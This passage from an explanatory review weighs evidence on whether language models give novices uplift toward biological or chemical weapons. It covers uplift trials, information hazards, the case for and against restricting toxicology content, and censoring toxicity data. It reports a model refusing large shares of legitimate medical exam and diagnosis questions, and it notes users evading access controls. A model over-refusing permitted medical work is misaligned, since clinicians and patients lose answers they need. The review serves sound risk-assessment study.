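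Amazon responded to the radiological finding by adding training examples aimed at the problem and updating its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Comparison with a model people already have

Developers of open-weight models often ask the narrower question of whether a new model helps more than the ones people can already download. Reflection AI calls this marginal risk and assessed it for its Beam model. An outside firm recruited 20 people without scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, and each had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. They had no other sources and did not know which model they were using.

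A specialist scored the plans against 14 criteria. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group would have averaged 1.1.

The trial had no internet-only group, so it cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. It shows that most novices failed a very demanding task in five hours, whichever model they had. Even this is uncertain with so few people, because one non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

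To illustrate how marginal risk differs from uplift, suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet, 40% with an existing open-weight model and 42% with a new one. The new model's uplift over the internet is 32 points, but its marginal risk over the existing model is only 2. The marginal risk matters when a developer is deciding whether to release the model, because people could still use the older one if the new one were withheld. Yet if five companies in turn each release a model 2 points better than the last, the success rate rises by 10 points even though no company reports a large increase. To detect this cumulative rise, a developer should include an internet-only group alongside the existing model, or always compare with the same old model.

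### What the trials imply for toxicology

Amazon's trial is the only one of these with a separate chemical group. Gupta and colleagues chose the substance for their participants and counted toxins as biological weapons, so the finding of no material chemical uplift applies mainly to acquiring, making and using a chemical already chosen. The trial did not test the choice of substance, where knowledge of medicines and poisons would probably matter most.

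Uplift in toxicology could be smaller than in virology, because public drug references give everyone the same starting point, much as the research paper did in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. But novices with full internet access scored only 10% on the pathogen questions, so having access to good sources does not guarantee that people can find or understand them. Only a trial could show which effect is stronger for drugs and poisons.

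Participants in the biology trial were also overconfident, with or without models. Among those who said they were 100% confident, average accuracy was about 45% with models and about 35% without. A layperson who is equally certain about a drug combination could accidentally come to harm.

Novice trials also exclude trained people. A pharmacist or chemist, for example, would have too much training for the chemical group in Amazon's trial. Anthropic thinks that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Trials that recruit only novices can't test that judgement.

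Developers also test chemistry less thoroughly than biology. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on those of government institutes. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it ran neither an uplift trial nor dedicated expert testing on chemical weapons. It reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than the earlier Mythos 5, so expensive tests were unlikely to change the assessment. This reasoning is sensible only if Mythos 5's chemical abilities are well understood.

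A toxicology trial could use harmless tasks, such as identifying the cause of a poisoning from case notes or explaining why two medicines are dangerous together. It should recruit pharmacy students as well as laypeople, and give the comparison group the drug references that a clinic would have. High uplift on those tasks would mostly mean that the model was good at medicine, so it would not be alarming by itself. To learn about misuse, the researchers would also need to test the later steps, using harmless substances in place of dangerous ones. Adding a group that used a version of the model with sensitive material removed would show how much the restriction reduces the model's medical help.

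## Trials of novices in the laboratory

Novices in the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did far better on most computer-based biology problems when they could consult models, but the trial included no hands-on work. A person can know what to do in a laboratory and still contaminate a sample, misread an instrument or run out of time. The best evidence on whether models help with laboratory work comes from a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the full results.

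### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some of the science but were new to laboratory work. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and LLMs. The LLM group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block hazardous requests switched off. The trial's network blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet-only group. Everyone took a four-hour class in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

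Participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of genetic material. The middle three formed the core sequence because making a virus from scratch requires all of them. For each task, the organisers set a goal and provided the equipment but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

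The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of three funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

With only nine successes, the trial rules out neither a moderate increase nor a moderate decrease in novices' success from using a model. The point estimate is that models made success about a fifth less likely. If one more person with a model had succeeded, the two groups' success rates would have been almost identical, and with two more the ratio of the rates would have been 1.18. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter, perhaps by misleading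 them, or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The trial tested only whether models helped, so it could not have found a significant harmful effect. It also had little chance of finding a modest benefit. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

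The result still contradicts what many experts expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results came out. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

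The trial's 4 successes in 77 give a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, which excludes the forecast success rate of 27%. A standard interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, which excludes the forecast gain of 15 points. But the forecast *ratio* of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12) lies inside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of summer 2025 did not turn large numbers of beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether they doubled a small chance of success. A doubling would also matter for catastrophic misuse, because a rise from 2 capable people in 100 to 4 in 100 would be serious if many people were trying.

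In response, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Results on the separate tasks look better for the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives these success rates:

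| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

The gap between the groups was clearest in growing cells, though it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group (p = 0.025). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

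These figures need some discounting because the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. Counting only people who kept attending also weakens the random assignment, because having a model may affect who stays. Even so, success, speed and number of attempts all point the same way, so a real benefit on this task is more likely than not.

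The model group also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person must pass each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead can show up again at every later step. A statistical model of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability of some benefit, depending on the task.

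Finally, the researchers pooled all five tasks. Their model treats the tasks as related, so that the result on each informs the estimates for the others, and allows for some participants being more skilled than others. For a typical task of this kind it estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range. For the core sequence the same model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The rise from the observed 0.79 to 1.32 reflects better results on individual tasks, since the number of people who finished all three did not change. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main result by coincidence.)

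Active Site registered the main outcome before the trial started. It registered the detailed analysis plan, which covered the separate tasks, the participants with good attendance and the time each task took, later but before the analysts knew who was in which group. The team devised the pooled estimates only after seeing how few participants had finished, and it describes the step-by-step evidence as exploratory. Pooling was a sensible response to sparse data, but the planned results deserve more weight than analyses chosen after seeing the data.

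### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The model group did worse on only one task, assembling DNA, and that task became central to an argument about what had held people back. Participants first choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them, which takes no manual skill. They then join the pieces at the bench.

By the trial's original count, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) ended up with the correct product, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that used participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones.

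| Model group, DNA assembly | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The hands-on success rate may therefore have been as high as 41%, about double the earlier figure. The models often gave wrong advice at the choosing stage, where a text-based assistant should be most useful.

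The 41% success rate is probably too high, and even at that rate most people with a workable approach failed. Rodriguez and colleagues classified people by their last attempt. Anyone who succeeded could stop there, so the 29 include every success, but they leave out anyone who chose correctly, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong approach. People who choose well may also be more careful at the bench. With only 29 people, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

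The counts also come only from the group with models, so they cannot show whether models misled people more often than web pages did. On the original, more generous count, the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

Participants' reports give some support to the view that practical skill was the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy culture or a steady hand looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Romero-Severson and colleagues also regard skill as the bigger barrier, although their small pilot provided weak evidence that a model can help with it. They gave ten laboratory employees with no bench experience a three-day procedure using bacteria.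 Three of the five with a model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue the opposing case, that laboratory skill is easier to acquire than people assume. They estimate that a beginner can learn routine manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while the expert judgement needed to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Much of their evidence concerns students and amateurs, many of whom had teachers. The Active Site trial offers better support, because 55% of people with no teacher and no model learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be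 hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and challenge the importance of tacit knowledge. Their main case is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their argument, he had no real scientific training, learned from the internet and repeatedly solved problems that his written sources did not cover. Brent and McKelvey conclude that know-how can be broken into parts, many of which a model could put into words. The case shows that a determined untrained person can sometimes do such work, but not how often, because nobody has counted the people who tried and failed. He also succeeded before chatbots existed, so the case is evidence that the barrier is lower than many believe, not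 that models provide uplift.

The two explanations overlap more than they appear to in the argument. In early sessions of the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. A trained technician would have ignored this advice at once, but recognizing that an instruction is wrong is itself a skill.

The explanations imply different results for newer models. If bad advice was the larger problem, novices should benefit more as the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes and answered badly written questions better. They expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but they base it only on the quality of the answers, since no novice carried out the improved advice.

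The models' expert judgement may improve more slowly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. An experienced researcher could supply such a hint but a novice usually could not, which is another reason to expect trained users to gain more from the models.

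Automation could also weaken the skill barrier by reducing the hands-on work a novice must do. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. Staff still built the system, prepared its materials and dealt with breakdowns. The project did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

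### What a null result can and cannot settle

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discussed its limits in an article published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. He thinks the trial suggests a lower current risk than benchmarks alone would, but says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. The trial could understate it if participants did not use the models well. Two in five of those with models never uploaded a photograph, even though a picture of a failed experiment can help a model find the fault. However, people who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so inexperience with chatbots is at best a partial explanation.

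Participants had some advantages over a person acting alone, since they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. However, they could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, ask an expert or continue past the eighth week, which made the work harder. The result applies to average beginners under those conditions, and a few unusually capable or persistent people could differ greatly from the average.

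Four new leading models came out during the trial, and by December 2026 all the models it tested were old. METR's article puts the cost at $1.9 million and recommends a large trial about every six months. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with access to models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

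Unpublished work may point to stronger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that novices with access to models could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. Their success does not show that the models helped, since 55% of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at growing cells. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the source of the claim, says the institute hopes to release more of these results. It also says that models tested up to October 2025 still struggled to design DNA constructs from start to finish, which is consistent with the bad advice that Active Site's participants received.

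### Would a toxicology laboratory be different?

No published trial appears to have compared novices with and without LLMs on hands-on chemistry. Active Site names chemical synthesis as a possible extension of its method. Signature Science (2026), a contractor, says it designs tests of biological and chemical laboratory uplift, but its announcement gives no results. The practical obstacles to making poisons therefore have to be inferred from how chemical work differs from biological work.

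Some barriers would probably be lower for novices in chemistry than in biology, because many chemicals can sit on a shelf between sessions, while cells die if neglected or contaminated. Others would probably be higher. Cells and viruses multiply, so a small success can grow, but a chemist has to make the whole quantity and loses some at each stage. Mistakes with toxic materials can injure the worker immediately, so the unlimited attempts allowed in the Active Site trial would be unrealistic. A failed culture is often visible, whereas a chemical product can look right and be something else. Checking it takes instruments and someone who can interpret them, and the trial's organisers supplied much of the equivalent testing for DNA.

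Toxins fall between the two fields, because producing one may involve both living organisms and chemical purification.

Choosing the wrong method during planning is the problem most likely to carry over from biology to chemistry. Choosing a method is intellectual work in both fields, and beginners would probably find mistaken advice just as hard to spot in chemistry. If newer models make fewer such mistakes in chemistry too, this obstacle will shrink, regardless of how difficult the hands-on work remains.

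A chemistry trial would be harder to run safely. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that no likely mistake in a test procedure should produce anything hazardous, which rules out much of chemistry. They also advise choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model. The Active Site result shows the problem with that advice, since a modest benefit is almost impossible to detect when nearly everyone fails. A more informative task would be one that about a third of beginners can finish unaided, divided into stages so that people who fail one can still attempt the next.

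In one possible trial, based on ordinary hospital work, novices could try to identify a common medicine in a prepared sample and measure how much of it is present, with or without a model. This would show whether models help with instruments, calibration and doubtful readings, which toxicologists deal with every day. It would not teach anyone to make a poison, but it would also show little about whether models help with production.

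## Arguments for and against restricting sensitive content

No trial has shown whether models help people make poisons, but developers can't wait for one before deciding which questions about drugs and poisons their models should answer. The case for restricting some content rests on four premises:

1. Some content makes an attack that kills many people more likely.
2. Language models make that content easier to find and apply.
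3. Restricting what models provide makes an attack less likely.
4. The restriction does less medical harm than the harm it prevents.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and each can be true of one kind of content but not another. A developer could have good reason to withhold help with enhancing a virus but not to withhold the treatment for an overdose.

### How true information can cause harm

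The first premise draws on the idea of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, are a "data hazard". An "idea hazard" is a general idea from which someone with the skills can work out the rest. An "attention hazard" arises when someone singles out an especially effective option. This helps attackers even if every method is already public, because they would otherwise have a huge number of possible methods to search through.

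In pharmacology, a production method would be a data hazard. A list that ranked poisons by their usefulness to an attacker would be an attention hazard, even if every fact in it came from a textbook. Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm, but he doesn't estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. His account shows that the first premise can be true, but doesn't establish whether it holds for drug information.

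Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest judging each case by how much the information adds to what is widely available and which other pieces an attacker would still need. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. Most clinical toxicology is low-risk by this test, because it helps little with producing or delivering a weapon.

Lewis and colleagues also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. This reasoning is sensible for a virus that could spread around the world, but less convincing for medical information, because withholding an answer can also kill someone.

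### The public-availability objection

The most common objection to restrictions is that a model can't do much damage by repeating what anyone can look up. Scientists made the same argument long before chatbots existed. In 2005 the journal *PNAS* delayed a paper that modelled an attack on the US milk supply with a bacterial toxin, after the US health department argued that the paper was useful to terrorists (McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*). The journal published it four weeks later without substantive changes (BioEd Online, *Bioterror paper gets online*). The Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill* quotes an editorial by Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal. Alberts wrote that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about how much toxin to use. That addresses the worry about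 the paper's data, but the paper still drew attention to a vulnerable target. It also alerted the people who could protect that target.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises the US Congress, published a similar judgement in a staff paper in January 2024. *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) states that "at this time, LLMs do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, because models offered no new information or laboratory instruction beyond what was on the internet and could not supply hands-on training. The paper does not necessarily represent the commission's official position.

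This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. The staff cited RAND's trial of 2023 models, in which teams with a model planned no better than teams without one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed four studies and came to much the same conclusion. It states that every study comparing models with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk. However, one of those studies, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was statistically significant.

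Later evidence weakens the commission's first reason more than its second. The trials on computer-based biology problems suggest that models can now give beginners more usable information than a web search does. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit on its core tasks, and it remains unsettled whether models can replace hands-on training. None of these studies tested knowledge of medicines.

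The commission's staff also set the wrong test by asking whether the information was new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models can reduce the expertise needed by combining and interpreting information already on the internet and tailoring it to a particular harmful purpose. Suppose a project depends on ten public facts, and a beginner has an independent 80% chance of finding and understanding each one. The beginner will get all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a model raises each chance to 95%, that rises to about 60%, even though the model has revealed nothing secret. The staff partly recognised this, writing that quickly collecting and summarising information could help a bad actor.

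This reply is weaker for clinical toxicology, where specialists have already collected the facts in drug references and poison databases. A model probably adds more where information is scattered and badly explained, as information on production is more likely to be than information on overdose. Only a comparison with existing sources can show how much a model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticises an early biosecurity study for omitting that comparison.

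### Whether restriction would stop an attacker

Peppin and colleagues argue that information is only an early step towards an attack, and cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If a lack of materials and equipment stops everyone else, restricting information will prevent few attacks.

Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, have three replies to the objection that equipment and materials remain obstacles even for people with the relevant knowledge. Automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to obtain. Some knowledge helps people get past those obstacles. Knowledge of a more dangerous weapon also raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain. The first reply is a forecast, and the other two apply mainly to knowledge about acquiring or improving a weapon. They give little reason to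 restrict information about treating poisoning.

Another objection to restriction is that determined experts can find the information elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues accept that sharing easily found information does little harm when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. But when attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, many of them might miss even an easily found fact. Restriction therefore makes most sense as a defence against people with limited skills.

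Experts do seek help from models, however. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people may have used its models to support biological weapons development (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful or contagious. Anthropic could not easily tell what the users intended, and said that state actors of concern routinely evade its access controls. The cases suggest that models are useful even to people who already have other sources, but they also show that some users get around restrictions.

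A strict policy at one company also achieves less if users can turn to a less restricted model. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) make this point in *BioTIER* after testing 52 models.

Secrecy can even help an attacker because, as Bostrom warns, people may value an idea more when they discover that someone is trying to hide it. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of public alarm backfiring. Japan became convinced by a treaty against biological weapons that Western powers considered them useful, and al-Qaeda started its own programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism. A model's refusal that explains exactly why a question seems dangerous could have a similar effect, so a brief refusal is probably safer.

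### What restriction costs medicine and defence

Restrictions that are too broad harm clinicians, poison centres and patients. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that this Anthropic model refused 222 of 1,273 questions (17.4%) in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. About 92% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the examination. On a test that uses medical images, its refusals included questions about how drugs act on receptors. It also refused 99.4% of the cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis.

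Fable 5 got 96.6% of the examination questions it answered right, so lack of knowledge was not the problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model takes over when a question is blocked. That did not happen in the tests, so people using a product with this fallback would lose less. Newer versions have also replaced Fable 5. Nobody has measured how many patients such refusals harm.

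Models may not refuse questions according to how hazardous they are. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested small models with questions about a hallucinogen that is illegal under US federal law but has low toxicity and is being studied as a treatment for depression. One model refused up to half of the questions about producing the drug and none of the questions close to hazardous biology. Another model did the reverse. The refusal rates for the drug mostly move in steps of 25 percentage points, so each probably rests on about four questions. The results still illustrate a risk for pharmacology that a model may learn to avoid controlled drugs rather than dangerous ones.

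Defensive research also depends on sharing information. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of bacterial toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not work against. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Lewis and colleagues argue that this also kept other laboratories from developing a treatment. When other teams eventually studied the bacteria, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the secrecy had delayed reassuring news. This is the well-known publication dispute closest to toxicology, and it favours the critics of restriction.

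The disputes over viruses are less clear. In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way, while supporters credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Ten years later a US advisory board recommended against publishing research that had made bird flu more contagious between mammals. Opponents of publication feared misuse, but people monitoring wild flu strains wanted to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues consider the bird flu argument largely unresolved, and think the case for publishing should meet a higher standard when the worst outcome is a catastrophic epidemic.

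The developer of a closed model can give different answers to different users and change its policy later, whereas a journal publishes a paper to everyone, usually permanently. When a model is restricted, clinicians and attackers can both still use textbooks and journals, but the delay may matter more to a doctor who has minutes to treat an overdose than to someone who has months to plan an attack.

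Better safeguards can make restrictions interfere less with medicine. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice in 2026. It refused 45.5% of risky biology questions in the first test and 73.5% in the second, while its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. The study doesn't show that a filter could become stricter on poisons without blocking clinicians, because its harmless set had only 144 questions, all about biology.

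### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that restricting some content costs 10 lives a year, because clinicians and patients get worse answers, and that an attack using it would kill 100,000 people. The restriction breaks even when:

required cut in annual probability = lives lost each year ÷ deaths in an attack = 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10,000

Cutting the annual probability of an attack from 1% to 0.99% would be enough. The answer changes greatly with the assumptions:

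| Lives lost each year | Deaths in an attack | Required cut in annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 |

The figure in the last row is close to the death toll from the drug-based aerosol in the Moscow theatre. A restriction that leads to 10 deaths a year would have to prevent an attack of that size every decade to be justified. The argument for restriction is therefore much stronger for pandemics than for most drugs and poisons. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that many policies on dual-use research already concentrate on pandemic-scale harm because preventing every conceivable biological harm is impossible.

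Whether a restriction can achieve the required cut in risk depends on how likely an attack is and how much models contribute. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. That drop of 0.85 percentage points is 85 times the break-even figure of 0.01. But the scenario goes far beyond anything the laboratory trials have found, and the safeguards included legally required screening of DNA orders as well as protections on the models. If the protections on models produced only a tenth of the drop, the reduction in this scenario would still be more than eight times the break-even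 figure.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to 13%. To achieve the break-even cut, a restriction would have to remove about 7% of the risk at the bottom of that range and less than 0.1% at the top.

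Both forecasts concern epidemics, and neither includes an estimate for poisons. If the annual probability of a poison attack that killed 100,000 people were below 1 in 10,000, even a restriction that prevented every such attack would save fewer than 10 lives a year on average, which could not justify causing 10 deaths a year. Better data may not be available soon. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make AI's effect hard to quantify.

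The medical harm is just as uncertain. If a filter blocked 100,000 legitimate questions about poisoning each year, and one refusal in 10,000 led to a death, it would cause 10 deaths a year. If one in 1,000 did, it would cause 100. A narrower filter that blocked only 1,000 legitimate questions would cause 0.1 deaths a year at the lower death rate, and would need to cut the probability of an attack by only 1 in a million to offset those deaths. Developers can do little to make the attack forecasts more certain, but they can measure how many legitimate questions their filters block and reduce that number.

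### Topic, level of detail and user

A developer can restrict a whole topic, a level of detail within it, or particular users. Restricting the whole topic of nerve agents, for example, could also block information about treating pesticide poisoning, because the treatments overlap.

| What the developer restricts | Effect on questions about nerve agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The model refuses them all, including questions about treatment | Blocks emergency care |
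| Level of detail | The model explains symptoms and treatment but not production or delivery | Some details serve both purposes |
| User | Approved specialists get fuller answers than the public | Checks take time, and approved people can misuse access |

Marshall and colleagues combine all three. Their most dangerous category covers narrow subjects that a model should refuse to discuss with general users. The second covers dual-use research, which a model should discuss only with vetted users. The third covers questions that a model should always answer, including those about general or commonly known facts on dangerous subjects. A question about a poison can therefore fall into any of the categories, depending on what the user wants to know.

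Decisions about restricting toxicology content should usually start with the level of detail. Withholding details of how toxic substances are produced should barely affect clinicians. Toxic doses are harder to classify because both doctors and poisoners can use them. Standard references already list these doses for medicines, so a model that withheld them would probably inconvenience doctors more than poisoners. Vetted access could help hospital toxicologists with more specialised questions. But a parent whose child has swallowed tablets has no credentials to check, so first aid and advice to call a poison centre must remain available to everyone.

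## Keeping hazardous data out of training

A developer can keep hazardous data out of a model's training as well as restrict its answers. This is difficult for poisons because the data that could guide a poisoner are also used to keep medicines safe. Drug designers encountered this problem with toxicity-prediction software before chatbots became common.

### Toxicity prediction and its reverse

Drug developers want to discard dangerous molecules before anyone takes them, and preferably before making them. They train a model on laboratory measurements of other molecules' toxicity. The model learns which structural features tend to accompany toxicity and uses them to score new candidates. The scores are rough, but ruling out bad candidates early saves money and protects trial volunteers.

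Other systems invent molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) explains that these systems must propose many different candidates, because most will fail for reasons unrelated to how well they bind to their target. A toxicity model can help rank the candidates by giving harmful ones lower scores.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had redirected a drug-discovery AI system towards toxicity. The system belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which was preparing a conference talk on the risks of its own technology. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the system produced deadly designs in under six hours. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) gives the number of candidates as 40,000. The team neither made nor tested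 any of them. The researchers later briefed the White House, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

The experiment shows that specialists who already have a working design system and toxicity data can quickly repurpose them for harm. It doesn't show that the molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or that anyone could make them. If 1% of the candidates met both conditions, there would be 400 usable designs, but finding them among 39,600 failures would take laboratory work that the software does not do. Stańczak and Niazi list this "synthesizability gap" among the field's hard limits. They also report that no generative system has yet brought to the clinic a small molecule against a genuinely new target of the kind they review. That record probably overstates the difficulty for an attacker, because a medicine has to work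 without doing much harm.

A new poison may also add little to the danger from existing ones. Von Csefalvay (2022) remarks in the subtitle of *A different shade of grey*, a reply to Urbina's team, that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents.

The system generated chemical structures. It was not an LLM and could not explain to a beginner how to use those structures, so the result is not evidence of what chatbots can do. But the two kinds of system may work together. Pannu and colleagues see early signs that LLMs can help people operate specialised biological models, and the same could become true in chemistry.

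### Altering chemical data

*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) compares three ways to protect a toxicity dataset before sharing it. The obvious one is to delete the most toxic molecules. The other two alter the data. Label noise adds random error to the measured values of the sensitive molecules, while feature noise keeps each value but attaches it to a different molecule with a similar structure. A successful method makes predictions unreliable for sensitive molecules but keeps them accurate for the rest.

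Deleting hazardous data can fail because models extrapolate. If toxicity rises steadily as a structural feature becomes more pronounced, a model trained only on mildly and moderately toxic compounds can continue the trend and recognise a severely toxic one.

The researchers started with artificial data and then used real measurements of lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for an oily solvent over water. Lipophilicity matters in drug design but isn't hazardous, so it served as a safe stand-in. They treated the highest 10%, 50% or 90% of values as sensitive. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the molecules in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the truth. With feature noise at its strongest, accuracy fell as follows:

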